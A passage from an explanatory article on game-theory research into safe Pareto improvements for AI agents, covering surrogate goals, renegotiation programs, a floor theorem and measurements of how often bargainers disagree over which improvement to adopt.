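A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes the surrogate as a "meaningless" extra goal that serves as a decoy. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named them in a blog post the following year.

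Suppose an attacker threatens to delete records worth 100 to a company unless the company's agent pays 20. The agent pays 80% of the time, and the attacker deletes the records whenever it refuses. The company loses 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 100 = 36 on average. It could use a surrogate goal as follows:

1. Before any threat arrives, the company changes its agent so that the agent also cares about a worthless file of random numbers.
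2. The company lets outsiders verify that the agent responds to threats against the file exactly as it responds to threats against the records.
3. The company makes the file slightly cheaper to attack, so attackers prefer to threaten the file.
4. The agent still pays 80% of the time. When it refuses, the attacker deletes the random numbers.

The company's average loss falls to 16. The attacker collects as much as before and spends slightly less on carrying out threats. The agent is no better at resisting threats, and if it gave in less often to threats against the file, attackers would go back to threatening the records.

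The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks the order of decisions may matter. If the company adopts the surrogate goal first, an agent that cares about the file will decide when to refuse. If the company sets the refusal policy first, knowing that only random numbers will be at risk, it may refuse more often. Attackers would then have less reason to accept the substitute.

Private information makes surrogate goals harder to use. As Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, neither side will usually know exactly how attractive each threat is to the other. To be confident that attackers will switch, the company may have to make the file much easier to attack than the records. But *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) shows that the target's bargaining position gets worse if the attacker would gain more from carrying out the surrogate threat than the original one.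 The company might then face bigger demands, so the change would no longer be safe.

### Renegotiation programs

A renegotiation program adds a second step to the bargaining and, unlike a surrogate goal, doesn't change what the agent cares about. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives an example in which two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their owners. The first slot is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, the second slot reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both owners get nothing.

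Suppose each assistant's original program always insists on its owner's favourite slot. Each assistant can put that program inside a renegotiation program, which works as follows:

1. It checks whether the other assistant also uses a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its original program.
2. If so, it works out what the two original programs would do against each other. Here, they would choose different slots.
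3. It proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both owners, such as the third slot.
4. If both programs propose the same outcome, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow their original programs.

Both owners get 1 instead of nothing. The new outcome does not have to be peaceful. In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems fail to agree on a successor's values and then fight for control, but without the doomsday device that one of them would otherwise have used.

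DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can use some renegotiation program without expecting to do worse than with its original program. The player gets the original program's outcome if the renegotiation proposals do not match, and does at least as well if they do. The proof assumes the player believes that others will not punish it for being willing to renegotiate, but it does not assume that players predict each other correctly or reach a Nash equilibrium.

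It also leaves open which outcome the programs will propose. To make a match more likely, the researchers let each program announce a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the sets overlap, a rule agreed in advance picks an efficient outcome from the overlap.

The main theorem gives each player a floor, which is their payoff in the efficient outcome that is worst for them. In the meeting game, the floor is 1 for each owner. The proof adds fallback outcomes to each player's set, but none that gives the other side more than its floor or what it would have got anyway, whichever is higher. A more generous fallback would tempt the other side to reject deals and wait for it. If both players add the permitted fallbacks, each gets at least their floor.

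This result also requires a player to be certain that the added outcomes will not make the other side less accommodating, and that the other side will at most accept some of them. The theorem assumes that the players know each other's payoffs, choose their programs independently and can read each other's programs perfectly. When a player expects to do equally well with or without the added outcomes, the researchers assume that it includes them.

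How much the floor is worth depends on the game. If 60/40 and 40/60 are the only efficient deals between Alice and Bob, each has a floor of 40. Even if both always demand 60, they each get 40, which is more than the original 35. But if they can divide the 100 in any way, one efficient deal gives Alice nothing and another gives Bob nothing. Both floors are then zero, so the theorem guarantees them no more than they would get from a clash that gives both zero. If the clash were instead a war that cost each of them 20, the theorem would raise the worst result from −20 to 0.

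The researchers also prove that their assumptions cannot guarantee much more than this. If each player expects the other to concede nearly everything in the last round of renegotiation, both make only tiny concessions and finish barely above the floor, however many rounds they have.

The belief about punishment is the weakest part of the argument. The Center on Long-Term Risk, where all three researchers worked, now says the program used in the theorem needs reworking. The program offers its fallback to any counterpart that renegotiates, so a counterpart has little to lose by bargaining harder. The program could make the offer only to counterparts that don't bargain harder, but the Center has not yet formally confirmed that this works. Agents might also rely on crude signs and demand more from anyone known to use safe Pareto improvements.

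### Choosing among improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk claims that safe Pareto improvements do not require agents to agree on what is fair. This is true of the original division. Alice and Bob can each believe that they deserve 60 and still prefer 30 to nothing when their demands clash.

But Alice and Bob may disagree about what should replace the clash. Alice might propose 40 for itself and 20 for Bob, and Bob the reverse. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining*, by Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, gives the example of two countries that would both rather settle a territorial dispute by lottery than by war. One accepts only a lottery that matches the odds of winning the war, and the other accepts only an even lottery, so they still disagree about fairness. The Center on Long-Term Risk has itself described such difficulties as "incompatibility problems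 all the way down."

Sauerberg and Oesterheld measured how often this problem arises in 350,000 random two-player games with three to nine options per player. The table compares three kinds of arrangement. In the first two, the players give delegates new instructions, as Aliceland and Bobbesia did, and one of the two also includes payments between the players. In the third, the players play a substitute game with meaningless moves and commit to real actions and payments that depend on its result.

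| Arrangement | Games with an improvement | Only one player can gain | Both prefer the same improvement | They prefer different improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New instructions | 6.4% | 0% | 6.2% | 0.2% |
| New instructions and payments | 12.1% | 0% | 4.7% | 7.4% |
| Substitute game and payments | 46.3% | 33.0% | 4.9% | 8.4% |

Payments made improvements more common but also made players more likely to disagree about which one to choose. They disagreed in about 61% of the games that had an improvement when payments were combined with new instructions, but rarely with new instructions alone. When players disagreed in the substitute game, each got only about 9% of its largest possible gain under the other's favourite improvement, compared with about 62% under the Nash bargaining solution. A shared standard of fairness would therefore still be useful for choosing the improvement.

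These percentages are weak evidence of how often real negotiators would disagree, because random games do not resemble typical negotiations. In most of the random games, no arrangement of the first two kinds helped. Under the third kind, the player with nothing to gain in the one-sided cases might refuse to take part unless it got something in return.

A dispute over improvements is less dangerous than the original dispute. If Alice and Bob cannot agree on a replacement for the clash, each still expects 35, provided that the second dispute doesn't cause another conflict. The floor theorem doesn't require agents to agree on a particular improvement, but it protects them only from outcomes worse than giving in completely.

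There is little evidence yet on whether AI agents would use any of these methods. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether current models recommend irreversible commitments that would rule out safe Pareto improvements, and whether the models suggest these improvements where they would clearly help. Its researchers have found current models mostly poor at reasoning about the subject, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal. They also plan to explain to AI companies how to avoid ruling out these improvements. For example, a rule that forbids an AI system from changing its values without human approval could prevent it from adopting a surrogate goal when no human is available.

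### When the parties also have private information

DiGiovanni sets private information aside but does not expect it to change which remedies are most promising. Macé and colleagues expect their result to extend to private information if agents could disclose it conditionally. Neither has shown this, and there are reasons to doubt it.

One difficulty is that the value of an improvement depends on what each side expects to happen without it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld note that these expectations are private and that agents have a reason to misstate them. If Alice claims to be sure that Bob would have backed down, it can ask for more in return for accepting any change. The researchers avoid this difficulty in their measurements by assuming that both sides know what each improvement is worth to the other.

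A lottery based on the public odds can also fail, even if it appears safe, because a state that secretly knows it is strong may expect more from war. A fixed division based on those odds can fail for the same reason. A simulated war that used the state's true strength would avoid this problem, but the state would first have to reveal that strength in a way its rival could verify.

In an ordinary missed sale, there may be no damage to reduce. When the seller that asks 1.99 loses the buyer with a value of 1.40, neither has harmed the other. The seller would gain nothing by selling at cost, and the buyer would gain nothing by paying its full value, so both floors are zero. The theorem would not recover the lost sale even if it applied to private information.
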